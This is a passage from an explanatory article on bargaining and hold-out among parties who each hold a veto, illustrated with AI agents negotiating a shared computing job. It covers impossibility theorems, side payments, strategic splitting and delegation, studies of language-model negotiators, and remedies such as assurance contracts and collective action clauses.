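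Added up from zero, these steps show that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/200 thousand dollars, or $18k if the value is $60k. This minimum averages $16.7k over all possible buyers, and by the same reasoning the seller must also gain $16.7k on average. The two parties therefore need $33.3k between them, but efficient trade creates only $16.7k on average. An outsider would have to contribute the other $16.7k.

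The calculation starts from a buyer with a value of zero, who must not expect to lose. If the rules could force that buyer to pay a fee, the fee could cover the missing money. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that give the parties reason to be honest and need no outside money, but may leave some of them expecting to do worse than if they had not traded.

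More elaborate haggling doesn't help either, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, since that would amount to choosing a worse strategy in the original procedure. So if no mechanism with honest reports meets the other three requirements, no series of offers and counteroffers does.

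When the conditions fail, a fixed price can sometimes produce every worthwhile trade. If the buyer's value is always higher than the seller's, any price between the two ranges works. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. This stops working if there is even a small chance of every value in between.

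The best two parties can do in the $100k example is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25k. A simple procedure studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus $25k, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.3k.

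A seller with a value of $30k therefore asks for $45k. A buyer with a value of $50k offers only $41.7k, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20k. If the buyer's value were $60k, it would offer $48.3k and they would trade. Overall, about 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the smallest gains, so the parties still capture 84% of the possible gains.

The theorem also assumes that a party values a dollar the same however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly. This result may help people more than it helps the five computing firms, whose agents consider only money.

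### Why larger groups do worse

With two parties, private information destroys only some of the gains. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a group that must say yes or no to a proposal under these conditions:

- Every member must agree. Members can pay one another, but they get no money from outside.
- Each member privately knows what a yes is worth to it, which may be less than nothing.
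- The members' values are independent, so one member's value reveals nothing about another's.

They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group accepts an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. Under the Coase theorem, by contrast, the group would always reach the efficient result.

For example, suppose that in a version of the computing job, each owner's cost is either zero or $20k, with equal probability, and the job is worth $12k per owner, or $60k with five owners. The average cost is $10k per owner, so in a large group the job is almost certain to be worthwhile.

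Let H be the probability that the job runs if a particular owner claims a high cost, and L the probability that it runs if the owner claims none. Both are calculated on the assumption that the other owners are honest. The argument has four steps:

1. An owner with a high cost needs an expected payment of at least 20H thousand dollars to break even.
2. An owner with no cost could claim a high one and receive the same payment. To keep it honest, the mechanism must pay it at least 20H too.
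3. The job brings in an average of 12(L + H)/2 thousand dollars per owner, which must cover these payments. This is possible only if H is at most three-sevenths of L. A high claim must therefore cut the chance of running the job by more than half.
4. In a large group, one owner's claim hardly affects the outcome, so H is nearly equal to L. Both conditions can hold only if H and L are close to zero.

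The table gives the figures for three group sizes. The third column assumes the job runs whenever it covers the claimed costs. The last column gives the highest possible probability under any honest, voluntary and self-financing mechanism.

| Owners | How often the job covers its costs | Chance that one claim decides the outcome | Highest possible chance that the job runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 25% | 44% |
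| 20 | 87% | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 94% | 3% | 0.5% |

To keep owners from exaggerating their costs, the group has to turn down nearly half of the jobs worth doing when there are five owners, and about 90% of them when there are twenty. With five owners, the group always runs the job if at most one of them claims a high cost, runs it four times out of five if two do, and refuses it if three or more do. An owner who falsely claims a high cost therefore risks losing the job, and this risk is high enough to deter false claims.

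If the job were worth at least $20k per owner, the assembler could pay every owner $20k, the highest possible cost, without asking about costs. The problem arises when the job is worth enough to cover the owners' actual costs but not enough to pay each of them that maximum.

This result depends on the owners' costs being independent. If they are correlated, the assembler can compare the owners' reports. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that even slight correlation can make almost any decision rule workable. The assembler offers each owner a set of bets on what the others will report, designed so that an owner does best by choosing the bet that matches its true cost.

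Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that this would work in a large group, because the organizer would have to know what each member believes about every other member. They consider procedures that use what members report but ignore who reports it, in groups whose members may know a lot about their neighbours but little about more distant members. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on the members' information. The group must then either stay close to the status quo or force losses on some members.

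Under such procedures, people who would lose from a change exaggerate their losses, and people who would gain understate their gains. Their only reason to be honest is the risk that a lie will stop the change, and that risk becomes negligible in a large group. Lehrer and Neeman point to American oil fields, where the owners of separate plots could gain by running a whole field as one unit. Oil was first discovered in the United States in 1859, but in 1975 as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely under joint operation, despite general agreement that it was efficient.

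An owner can also exaggerate its cost by voting no. If it turns down $12k today, the assembler may conclude that its cost is high and offer $22k tomorrow. Piazolo and Vanberg study this signalling in a game with one proposer and two responders, each of whom privately knows how willing it is to agree. Refusing should be riskier under majority rule, where the proposer can turn to the other responder, than under unanimity, where the proposer needs both and cannot ignore a refusal.

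### What it costs to pay for honesty

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honesty each party's best policy whatever the others report. It works by paying each owner an amount that doesn't depend on its own report, provided the job goes ahead. Suppose the job is worth $100k to the buyer and each of the five owners has a cost of $10k:

1. The buyer reports its value and the owners report their costs. The job runs if the value is at least as large as the total cost. Here the total cost is $50k, so it runs.
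2. Each owner receives the highest cost it could have reported without stopping the job. The other four report $40k in total, so this is 100 − 40, or $60k.
3. The buyer pays the lowest value it could have reported without stopping the job. This is the owners' total cost, $50k.

The owners receive 5 × 60, or $300k, and the buyer pays $50k. Somebody else has to supply the remaining $250k.

An owner can't gain by exaggerating its cost. If its real cost is $10k and it reports $59k, it still receives $60k. If it reports more than $60k, it stops the job and misses out on a $50k gain. Understating doesn't help either. Suppose an owner's real cost is $65k, which makes the job cost more than it is worth. The owner could make the job run by reporting $10k, but it would receive only $60k and lose $5k.

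The shortfall is so large because the mechanism gives each party the full benefit of its participation. The job's surplus is $50k, and it would disappear if any of the six parties refused. The mechanism therefore gives a gain of $50k to each of the five owners and to the buyer. These gains total $300k, which exceeds the surplus by $250k. In general, with n essential owners and a surplus of S, the shortfall is nS. If twenty owners had costs of $2.5k each, the surplus would still be $50k, but the shortfall would be $1 million.

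The mechanism would still be $200k short even if everyone knew that the job was worth $100k and the buyer paid all of it. The organizer couldn't easily recover the money by charging the parties to take part. An owner with a high cost expects to gain little from the mechanism, so it would stay out if the fee were large.

A different payment formula couldn't remove the problem entirely. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, Vickrey showed that no mechanism for trade can always be efficient and self-financing while also making honesty each participant's best strategy, whatever the others do. Some mechanisms give up one of these requirements to keep the others, for example by letting some worthwhile jobs fail.

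### What language models do with private information

These theorems describe parties that exploit private information as far as they can, which language-model agents may not do. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts.

In the standard game, a seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40, though the seller knew that both were equally likely. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and could send messages. If they had not agreed after ten rounds, both got nothing. The prompts gave the payoff formulas and discount factors but no advice on strategy.

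A buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, because the seller might then ask for less. Liang and Xu compared the agents' behavior with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and draws the correct conclusions from the other side's offers. The table gives the results for the main set of 2,160 negotiations, in which each model played against a copy of itself.

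| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gains, after discounting for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents nearly always agreed but took more than twice as long as the equilibrium predicts. The discounted figure depends heavily on the discount factors, some of which were as low as 0.4. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test because a round between AI agents can take only seconds.

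High-demand buyers rarely hid that their demand was high. When buyers made the opening offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so the offer usually revealed the buyer's type. Liang and Xu classified the reasoning behind each move and found that high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in 13.8% of their moves on average, while low-demand buyers tried the reverse in 1.3% of theirs. High-demand buyers did this least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they should do it most.

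The three models in the lowest tier made a more basic mistake. In 19.2% of negotiations, they signed contracts that lost money for one side, although their instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. A firm that relies on a weak agent may therefore have to worry about its own agent accepting too little, as well as the other side claiming too much.

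The high agreement rate doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the resale price was always above the production cost. Both sides knew that trade was worthwhile and had to settle only the quantity and payment. A harder test would give the seller a private cost that sometimes exceeds the product's value to the buyer.

Values overlapped in a chip-trading study by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, in which 216 people played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while the value of every other colour was private and ranged from $0.10 to $1.00. The players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game, and people earned real money from their gains.

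The researchers then replayed the 144 games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They began with the known range of values, ruled out values that didn't fit the other players' decisions, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. They accepted any offer that left them better off.

The table shows the results with three chip colours. The second column compares the group's total gain with the most it could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off. The other two columns describe only proposals that led to a trade.

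| Players | Share of possible gains | Average gain to the proposer | Average chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, the opposite of exaggerating their demands. With two chip colours, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on the trades it proposed that another player accepted, although its prompt included an instruction never to propose a trade at a loss. People tended to propose one-for-one trades. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often refused, but their groups still did best.

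The Bayesian agents' approach suits this game because a proposer needs only one of the other two players to accept. If each accepts an offer with an independent probability of 60%, the trade goes through 84% of the time, compared with 36% if both had to accept. A refusal also did little harm, since more proposals usually followed.

Neither experiment tests a many-party veto. Liang and Xu's negotiations had only two parties, and no player in the chip game could stop a trade that another was willing to make. The language models in Qian and colleagues' study date from May 2024, so their generosity may be weak evidence of how current models behave. A direct test would give each owner agent a private cost and a veto, and compare its claims with that cost as the group grows from two owners to twenty.

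### If agents could prove their costs

The theorems assume that nobody can check a claimed cost. If AI agents could prove their costs, the assembler would no longer have to pay them to be honest. In the $100k job, it could pay each owner its proven $10k and divide the $50k surplus equally among all six parties. Each owner would get $18.3k, and the job would need no subsidy. An owner could still hold out for more, but it couldn't pass off the extra as a cost.

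Some costs are easy to check. For example, the owner of standard processors could show a binding offer from another customer. Commercial purchasing systems already use cost-verification databases, which Liang and Xu left out to observe the models' own behaviour. But an owner's cost is what it would earn if it refused, and often there is no record of that. For instance, a firm has no invoice showing how much it would lose if a rival learned something from its dataset.

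Letting everyone read an agent's code and instructions wouldn't be enough either. If the network firm's instructions list a cost of $30k, everyone can see what the firm told its agent, but the real cost may still be $10k. Proof of the real cost would have to come from a source the firm can't manipulate, such as an auditor or a market price. It would also have to be complete, because the firm could show another customer's offer of $30k and leave out the $20k it would have to spend to serve that customer.

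Owners with low costs would not want to prove them, but their costs might be revealed anyway. If proof is free and everyone is known to have it, the owners with the highest costs will show theirs to be paid more. The assembler then knows that the rest have lower costs and reduces its offer to them. Now the highest-cost owners among the rest gain by showing their proof. This continues until the assembler can infer that any owner that stays silent has the lowest possible cost.

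This reasoning fails if some high-cost owners can't prove their cost, because low-cost owners can then pretend to be among them. Suppose half the owners have a cost of $20k, the other half have no cost, and one in five of the high-cost owners can't prove theirs. If the assembler pays $20k for a proven cost and $1k to everyone else, a tenth of the owners will refuse because $1k doesn't cover their cost. Everyone then consents 59% of the time with five owners and 12% of the time with twenty, the same as with the uniform offer.

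## What paying for consent rewards

Proving an owner's cost doesn't settle how much of the surplus the owner should get. Its share also depends on its bargaining position, which it can often improve beforehand, for example by sending a second agent with its own veto. Side payments solve a problem for groups that need everyone's consent, but they also make such moves profitable.

### Turning a group's gain into everyone's gain

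Suppose the five firms consider moving their computing job to a cheaper data centre, which would help three of them and hurt the other two. The table shows the effects in thousands of dollars.

| Firm | Gain from the move | Side payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | pays 33 | 7 |
| Dataset | 10 | pays 3 | 7 |
| Processors | 5 | receives 2 | 7 |
| Storage | −8 | receives 15 | 7 |
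| Network | −12 | receives 19 | 7 |

Without payments, the storage and network agents vote no, and the group misses a total gain of $35k. The payments give each firm a fifth of that total. If gᵢ is what firm i gains from the move itself and G is the sum of all five gains, firm i receives

tᵢ = G/5 − gᵢ,

where a negative number means that it pays. The payments add up to zero, so the firms need no outside money, and every firm comes out ahead whenever G is positive. The same formula would also settle a choice between several data centres. Since each firm always ends up with a fifth of G, all five prefer the site with the largest total.

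The network firm receives the most because the move hurts it the most. That is fair if the harm is real and nobody chose it. But the formula also divides G by the number of firms in the talks, and it takes each firm's gains and losses as given. A firm can therefore change its payment if it can alter the number of firms, or any firm's gains or losses, before the talks begin.

### Promises that tilt the outcome

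The outcome also depends on who can promise payments and whether anyone else has to agree to them. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, models a game in which all players first simultaneously announce binding side payments that depend on what the players later do. No one can turn down a payment. The players then play the game with the payments added. The outcome can still be inefficient, even though everyone knows all the payoffs and making promises costs nothing.

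A prisoner's dilemma, one of the games they consider, shows why. Suppose firms A and B can each share a dataset or withhold it. If both share, each earns $20k. If only one shares, it loses $10k, while the other has both datasets to itself and earns $40k. If neither shares, both earn nothing. The table gives these illustrative payoffs in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

| What the firms do | No promises | Both promise a bonus | A changes its promise |
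|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Only A shares | −10, 40 | 11, 19 | −10, 40 |
| Only B shares | 40, −10 | 19, 11 | 29, 1 |
| Neither shares | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With no promises, each firm does better by withholding, whatever the other does. The second column shows the payoffs when each firm promises the other a $21k bonus for sharing. Each then does better by sharing, and together they earn the full $40k.

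But firm A can earn more than $20k. It drops its bonus and makes two other promises. If it shares, it will give B's $21k back, so it no longer has any reason to share. If it withholds and B shares, it will pay B $11k, which is just enough to make sharing worthwhile for B. As the last column shows, A withholds, B shares, and A earns $29k. The two firms together earn $30k, which is $10k less than before.

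B can do the same to A. Either firm can cancel the other's promise by promising to give the money back, and then buy the outcome it wants. Each firm is therefore content with its promises only if it gets nearly $30k. Since the two firms have at most $40k between them, no pair of announced promises is stable.

Promises can also fail because nobody gains by making one alone. In a variant of the example, a firm that withholds while the other shares earns $50k, and the other loses $60k. If A shares, it would have to pay B $30k to share too, which is more than the $20k A would earn. If A withholds, it would have to pay B $60k to share, and A would earn only $50k. So if B promises nothing, A is better off promising nothing too. Both firms then withhold, although they could both be $20k richer if each promised to pay the other $31k if it withholds while the other shares.

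Adding a third player doesn't remove this problem. Jackson and Wilkie find that with three or more players, any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes can remain an equilibrium when players can first promise each other payments. For example, A can promise to pay firm C a huge sum if A ever shares. B would then have to cover that sum to persuade A to share. With only two firms, A would have to promise the penalty to B, and B could return it at no net cost. Better outcomes may also be stable, but nothing ensures that the players reach them.

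### Contracts that everyone has to accept

Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and colleagues use a different procedure in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). They work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Programs that learn side by side often end up like the two firms with no promises. The researchers therefore add a contracting stage:

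1. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies transfers of reward that depend on what the agents do.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it.
3. If they all accept, the contract binds everyone. If anyone rejects it, the game goes ahead without a contract.

They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then gives the group the largest possible total reward. They assume that everyone can observe the full state of the game and that the range of possible contracts is rich enough.

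In the first version of the dataset game, for example, neither firm shares if B rejects A's contract, and both get nothing. A therefore proposes that both share, that B pay A just under $20k, and that a firm that withholds pay the other a $50k fine. B gains slightly by accepting, and the fine makes both firms share. A earns almost $40k.

With any number of agents, the proposer has to give each of the others what that agent would get after a rejection, and it keeps the rest. Since those amounts are fixed, the proposer earns most by choosing the plan with the largest total. Its interest matches the group's only because it takes the whole gain.

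In the computing job with zero fallback payoffs, the proposer would therefore keep almost all of the $100k, even though every other agent has a veto. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer kept only $28k at a discount factor of 0.9, because an agent that refused an offer might make the next one. Here a refusal ends the contracting, so a veto protects an agent from loss but doesn't get it a larger share.

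The result also depends on having a single proposer. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives a counterexample with two proposers. Somebody must therefore decide in advance who writes the contract, and in the computing job that decision is worth $100k. The theorem doesn't cover how the firms would agree on a proposer.

The researchers tested contracts in five environments. Two were single-move games, a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. The others simulated traffic, pollution management and harvesting from a shared resource. In the pollution game, all the agents benefit from clean water, but each would rather leave the cleaning to others. A contract can pay an agent for the waste it removes. Agents with contracts generally earned more as a group than agents that learned separately without them.

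This was hard for the agents to learn because an agent can't tell whether a contract is worth accepting until it has seen how everyone behaves under it, and it won't see that if the group keeps rejecting contracts. The researchers' training method gets around this by first having the agents practise under many different contracts, and only then having them learn which ones to propose and accept.

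The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to agents that observe only part of the game and to more limited sets of contracts. It finds that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward. A designer who wants higher total reward should therefore offer the agents more contracts, although a larger set also gives them more to explore.

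*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, 2024), a master's thesis from the same university, examines the problem in agents built on large language models. These agents can negotiate in words, but that doesn't guarantee success. In CT-Bench, for example, contracts over points hardly helped the players reach their goals.

The theorem treats the set of agents and each agent's payoff after a rejection as fixed. It doesn't cover a firm that can create another agent or choose its agent's preferences.

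### One owner, two vetoes

Suppose two parties must agree on how to divide $100k, and both get nothing if they fail. Nash's bargaining solution gives each $50k. If one party instead sends two agents, each with a veto, the solution divides the money into three equal shares. That party then collects $66.7k, though it contributes nothing more than before.

John Harsanyi described the same effect in reverse in 1977. If two of three bargainers merge and negotiate as one, their joint share falls from two-thirds to half. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox because we would expect joining forces to make people stronger.

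If one of n parties sends k agents, that party's share is

k/(n − 1 + k).

A firm in the computing job could raise its share from $20k to $33.3k by sending two agents instead of one, or to $71.4k by sending ten. The other four firms have the same reason to send more agents. If every firm sends two, each gets $20k again, but the group now needs ten consents instead of five. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of commitments, that increase can lose the group most of the surplus.

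The extra money doesn't always come from the extra veto. In Baron and Ferejohn's model under unanimity, let pᵢ be the chance that party i writes the next offer, and wᵢ the share of the surplus it expects. When it proposes, it pays the others δ times what they expect, and otherwise it receives δwᵢ. So

wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − δ(1 − wᵢ)) + (1 − pᵢ)δwᵢ,

which simplifies to wᵢ = pᵢ. A party expects exactly its share of the turns to propose. If one of two parties splits in two and each of its agents gets a turn, it has two-thirds of the turns and expects $66.7k. If its two agents must share one turn, it still expects $50k, although it now has two vetoes.

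Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* reaches a consistent result for mergers. In its model, players who join a coalition keep their own chances to make proposals. Under this model, joining is no longer a disadvantage in an example from earlier work.

Turns to make proposals matter less when an assembler buys consents one by one and pays on signing. The last owner to sign then gets $50k of the $100k. If that owner splits its input into two essential parts and sells both last, it gets $50k for one and $25k for the other. Each contract is a separate two-sided bargain, so a second veto is worth money by itself.

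Splitting also defeats some mechanisms that reward honesty. With a job worth $100k and five owners whose costs are $10k each, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from the previous section pays each owner $60k. If the network firm divides its link into two parts that cost $5k each and registers a separate agent for each part, each of its agents receives $100k minus the other agents' $45k in costs, or $55k. The firm collects $110k instead of $60k, and both agents report their costs truthfully.

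Computer scientists call the equivalent trick in auctions a false-name bid. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 2004 that bidders in an auction of several items can gain by using more than one identity under this mechanism. They also proved that no auction of this kind can both rule out such gains and always be efficient. They were concerned because an internet bidder can easily open several accounts. Registering a second software agent may be just as easy, but in a veto game the owner also needs an input it can split into parts that are each essential to the others.

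The evidence that parties gain by splitting is mostly mathematical. In *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, Upmann and Müller (2013) model a firm with two groups of workers and show that at least one group gains by refusing to merge into a joint union. That gives workers a motive for separate unions but doesn't establish that actual unions stay separate for this reason. The tests of formal contracts also can't show whether AI agents would split, because the number of agents in each game was fixed.

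### Sending someone tougher

A firm can get a larger share without a second agent by sending one that is harder to please than the firm itself. Suppose all five inputs would sit idle without a deal, but the network firm builds an agent that acts as though the firm's input could earn $30k elsewhere. If the others bargain with the agent on that basis, Nash's solution gives the firm $44k, the same as if the $30k were real. The firm doesn't have to lie, because the agent really would refuse less than $30k.

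This works like the commitments to refuse discussed earlier, and has the same drawback when everyone does it. If all five agents act as though their inputs could earn $15k elsewhere, each firm gets $15k plus a fifth of the remaining $25k, which is the same $20k as before. But the agents now turn down any job worth less than $75k, so the firms lose jobs that would have cost them nothing to do.

The voting rule affects whether a tough delegate is useful. In *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010), voters or districts may gain by choosing delegates whose preferences differ from their own. A delegate who is reluctant to change the status quo negotiates better, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to get into the majority coalition. The larger the majority a decision needs, the more voters gain by sending a reluctant delegate, so projects that would benefit people may fail.

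Unanimity is the extreme case, since nobody can leave the reluctant delegate out. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, a good fallback payoff helped a player only under unanimity, which supports this part of the argument. However, those fallback payoffs were real and assigned by the experimenters, and nobody in the experiment chose a delegate.

A party can also be a group that has to agree internally before it can accept a deal. In 2005, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti analysed alliances that negotiate with an outsider. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi use two countries that must share a treaty's gains to study how bargaining inside each country affects its power over the other. A firm might set up a similar need for internal agreement by making its agent get approval from several departments.

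The evidence from language models is more about the deals that tough bargaining loses than the better terms it wins. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' building negotiations, a single greedy agent made agreement much less likely. A firm that sends such an agent gets more only if the better terms make up for the lost deals.

### Does it matter which agent says no?

A firm would gain little by choosing its delegate carefully if all agents responded to a request in much the same way. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' responses differ by having fifteen language-model agents play 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for money. The agent being asked had a fictional $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, though it could donate if it thought this reasonable. The other agent was raising money for a cause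 and could appeal to emotion or logic but not threaten or deceive. Each had up to ten turns.

Every agent played both roles against every other agent, so the researchers could separate the influence of the two sides. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, while which agent asked for it explained 2%.

A few extreme agents account for part of this gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two others were unusually generous because the researchers had fine-tuned them on persuasive dialogues. Without these five as holders, and without the two fine-tuned models as requesters, the split was 22% to 4%, so the holder still mattered more than the requester.

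Holders that refused the first request generally lost the least. In 47% of games the holder gave nothing, and in 11% it gave everything. If its first gift was more than $50, it eventually gave away the full $100 in 95% of cases. How well a model raised money did not predict how well it refused requests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was one of the better fundraisers but gave away 30% of its own money.

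An owner could also train its agent to be tougher. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 842 refusals by two of the most resistant agents, and the share it gave away fell from 95% to 1%. When another small model was fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues with almost no refusals among them, its losses rose from 12% to 84%. A firm that trains its agent to sell may therefore make it worse at protecting the firm's money.

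But a holder that refuses in this game keeps the $100 and blocks no joint project, so its best policy is to refuse every request. An agent that refused every request in the computing job would earn its firm nothing. The experiment shows that the choice of agent can determine how much money changes hands, but it doesn't show that a tougher agent does better when both sides need a deal. The size of the effect may also depend on the instruction to keep the money, since the researchers didn't test holders without it.

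### Rights to object

Splitting and tough delegates both rely on an existing veto, but a new party could also acquire a right to object in order to sell it. Suppose an outsider gets a legal claim to part of the dataset, and the computing job can't run until the outsider drops the claim. The outsider supplies nothing, but an equal division among six veto holders gives each $16.7k, so the five original firms each get $16.7k instead of $20k.

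The outsider would pay up to $16.7k for such a claim, and others might follow. If a claim costs $2k to acquire, newcomers keep arriving until each veto is worth $2k. Outsiders then hold 45 of the 50 vetoes. They receive $90k but have spent $90k on their claims, so as a group they gain nothing. The five firms that do the work share the other $10k.

An existing party can do something similar by improving what it gets if the deal fails. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* touches on this incentive. Its proposer pays each agent only what that agent would get after a rejection, so an agent can earn more by raising that amount. If a firm spends $10k preparing its input for another use, and this raises its fallback payoff by $15k, it gains $5k. But if the computing job goes ahead, the firm never uses the input that way, and the five firms together are $10k poorer.

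Much of the argument about new objectors is theoretical, but people have bought claims and then held out. In 1996 the hedge fund Elliott Associates paid about $11 million for defaulted bank loans with a face value of about $21 million, which Peru had guaranteed. It turned down the restructuring that most other creditors accepted. In 2000 it won a court order in Brussels that stopped Peru from paying those creditors, and Peru settled for about $56 million.

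Peru really did owe the debt that Elliott claimed. Invented objections are harder to document, because a successful one looks like a real grievance. A group that refuses to pay any objectors will harm some people with good reason to object, like the neighbour whose house would lose $170k in value. Paying every objector invites more objections. Charging people to object would discourage some invented claims, but might also silence a neighbour who can't afford the charge.

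## Rules and mechanisms that limit hold-out

A fee for objecting is one of several rules that can make hold-out less profitable. All of them have drawbacks, because no mechanism for a large group can be voluntary, get truthful reports from participants, run without outside money and still complete most of the deals worth making. A designer has to compromise on at least one of these four properties.

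Suppose a buyer values a job at $100k and needs inputs from five owners, who could earn $5k, $10k, $10k, $15k and $30k elsewhere. These fallback payoffs add up to $70k, so the job would create a surplus of $30k. Each owner knows only its own figure, and the buyer knows none of them.

### Keeping every veto and losing some good deals

An assurance contract binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. When a job needs every input, the contract works like this:

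1. The buyer offers each owner a price, with the same deadline for all.
2. Each owner accepts or refuses.
3. If all of them accept, the buyer pays and the job runs. If anyone refuses, every offer lapses and the buyer gives up the job.

An owner does best to accept any price above its fallback payoff. It can't gain by waiting to sign last, because a refusal ends the deal instead of letting that owner bargain alone with a buyer who badly needs to close. Nobody sells at a loss, and the rule needs no outside money. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) traces offers of this kind back at least to Wicksell.

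The buyer may struggle to keep its promise to give up if any owner refuses. Suppose all the fallback payoffs were zero and the buyer offered each owner $15k. If four accept and one refuses, the buyer will owe the four $60k when the job runs, so it would rather pay the fifth up to $40k than lose the job. Owners who foresee this will each refuse the first offer, hoping to be the fifth. Making payment due only if all sign doesn't prevent this, because an owner can still wait to sign.

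Yu (2025), in *A General Theory of Holdouts*, finds that a unanimity rule can resolve hold-out if the organiser can commit to calling off the deal when anyone refuses. Yu, whose theory covers company takeovers and debt restructuring, attributes the absence of such rules in practice to a lack of commitment. A program could hold the buyer's money in escrow and return it after one refusal. But the buyer could then offer a new contract, just as a buyer could let a renegotiable option lapse and make a lower offer.

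Even a buyer that makes a firm commitment still has to work out what to offer. If it offers each of the five owners $20k, which uses up the whole value of the job, the owner with a fallback payoff of $30k still refuses. The more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse.

Having more owners than the buyer needs can limit hold-out, depending on where their property is. Suppose each of 100 owners independently has an even chance of accepting. If the buyer needs one owner from each of ten regions with ten owners apiece, it succeeds about 99% of the time. If it instead needs all ten plots at any one of ten sites, it succeeds about 1% of the time. Kominers and Weyl suggest that this difference may explain why hold-out caused little trouble in early sales of radio spectrum but worried people when American regulators wanted to assemble large adjoining blocks.

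One proposal was to let the regulator move broadcasters to other frequencies, so that any set of bands could form a block. In the example, the buyer would then need any ten of the 100 owners, and would almost always find them. However, the broadcasters would lose the right to stay on their current frequencies.

### Letting most owners bind the rest

A group can also replace its members' separate vetoes with one collective vote:

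1. Before any offer arrives, the group fixes the share of the price that each owner will receive.
2. The buyer makes one offer for all the inputs.
3. The owners vote. If those holding at least, say, 75% of the shares accept, the sale binds everyone.

If five owners split an $80k offer equally, each would get $16k. Four vote to accept, so the job runs. No owner can demand a bigger cut, because the shares are fixed, and each does best to vote honestly. But the fifth owner, who could have earned $30k elsewhere, ends up $14k worse off.

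A vote also ignores how much each owner gains or loses, so, like majority rule, it can pass a harmful sale or block a good one. If the fallback payoffs were $5k, $5k, $5k, $17k and $17k, only three owners would accept $16k, and the group would miss a gain of $31k. Kominers and Weyl (2010) point out in *Concordance among Holdouts* that the best threshold depends on how the owners' values are distributed, which a designer may not know.

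Some governments skip the vote and take land at an official valuation. This overcomes hold-out, but developers may know much more than the government about how much the owners value their land. If the sites developers most want are also the ones that owners value far above the official price, developers will tend to propose the most harmful projects. Kominers and Weyl therefore want the owners to keep at least a collective veto.

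The collective action clause in government bonds is a well-known version of the collective vote. It lets a large majority of bondholders accept new payment terms on behalf of all of them. Lenders agree to the clause when they buy the bond, before they know whether they will want to hold out. A similar clause in Peru's loan contracts could have bound Elliott Associates.

The clauses that became common in the early 2000s mostly required a separate vote for each series of bonds. The World Economic Forum's *A better way to restructure government debt* (2014) explains that a creditor could block the restructuring of a series by buying about 25% of it. If a series with a face value of $200 million trades at 30% of that value, a blocking stake costs about $15 million. Greece faced holdouts of this kind in its 2012 restructuring and eventually paid them in full, at a cost of €6.5 billion.

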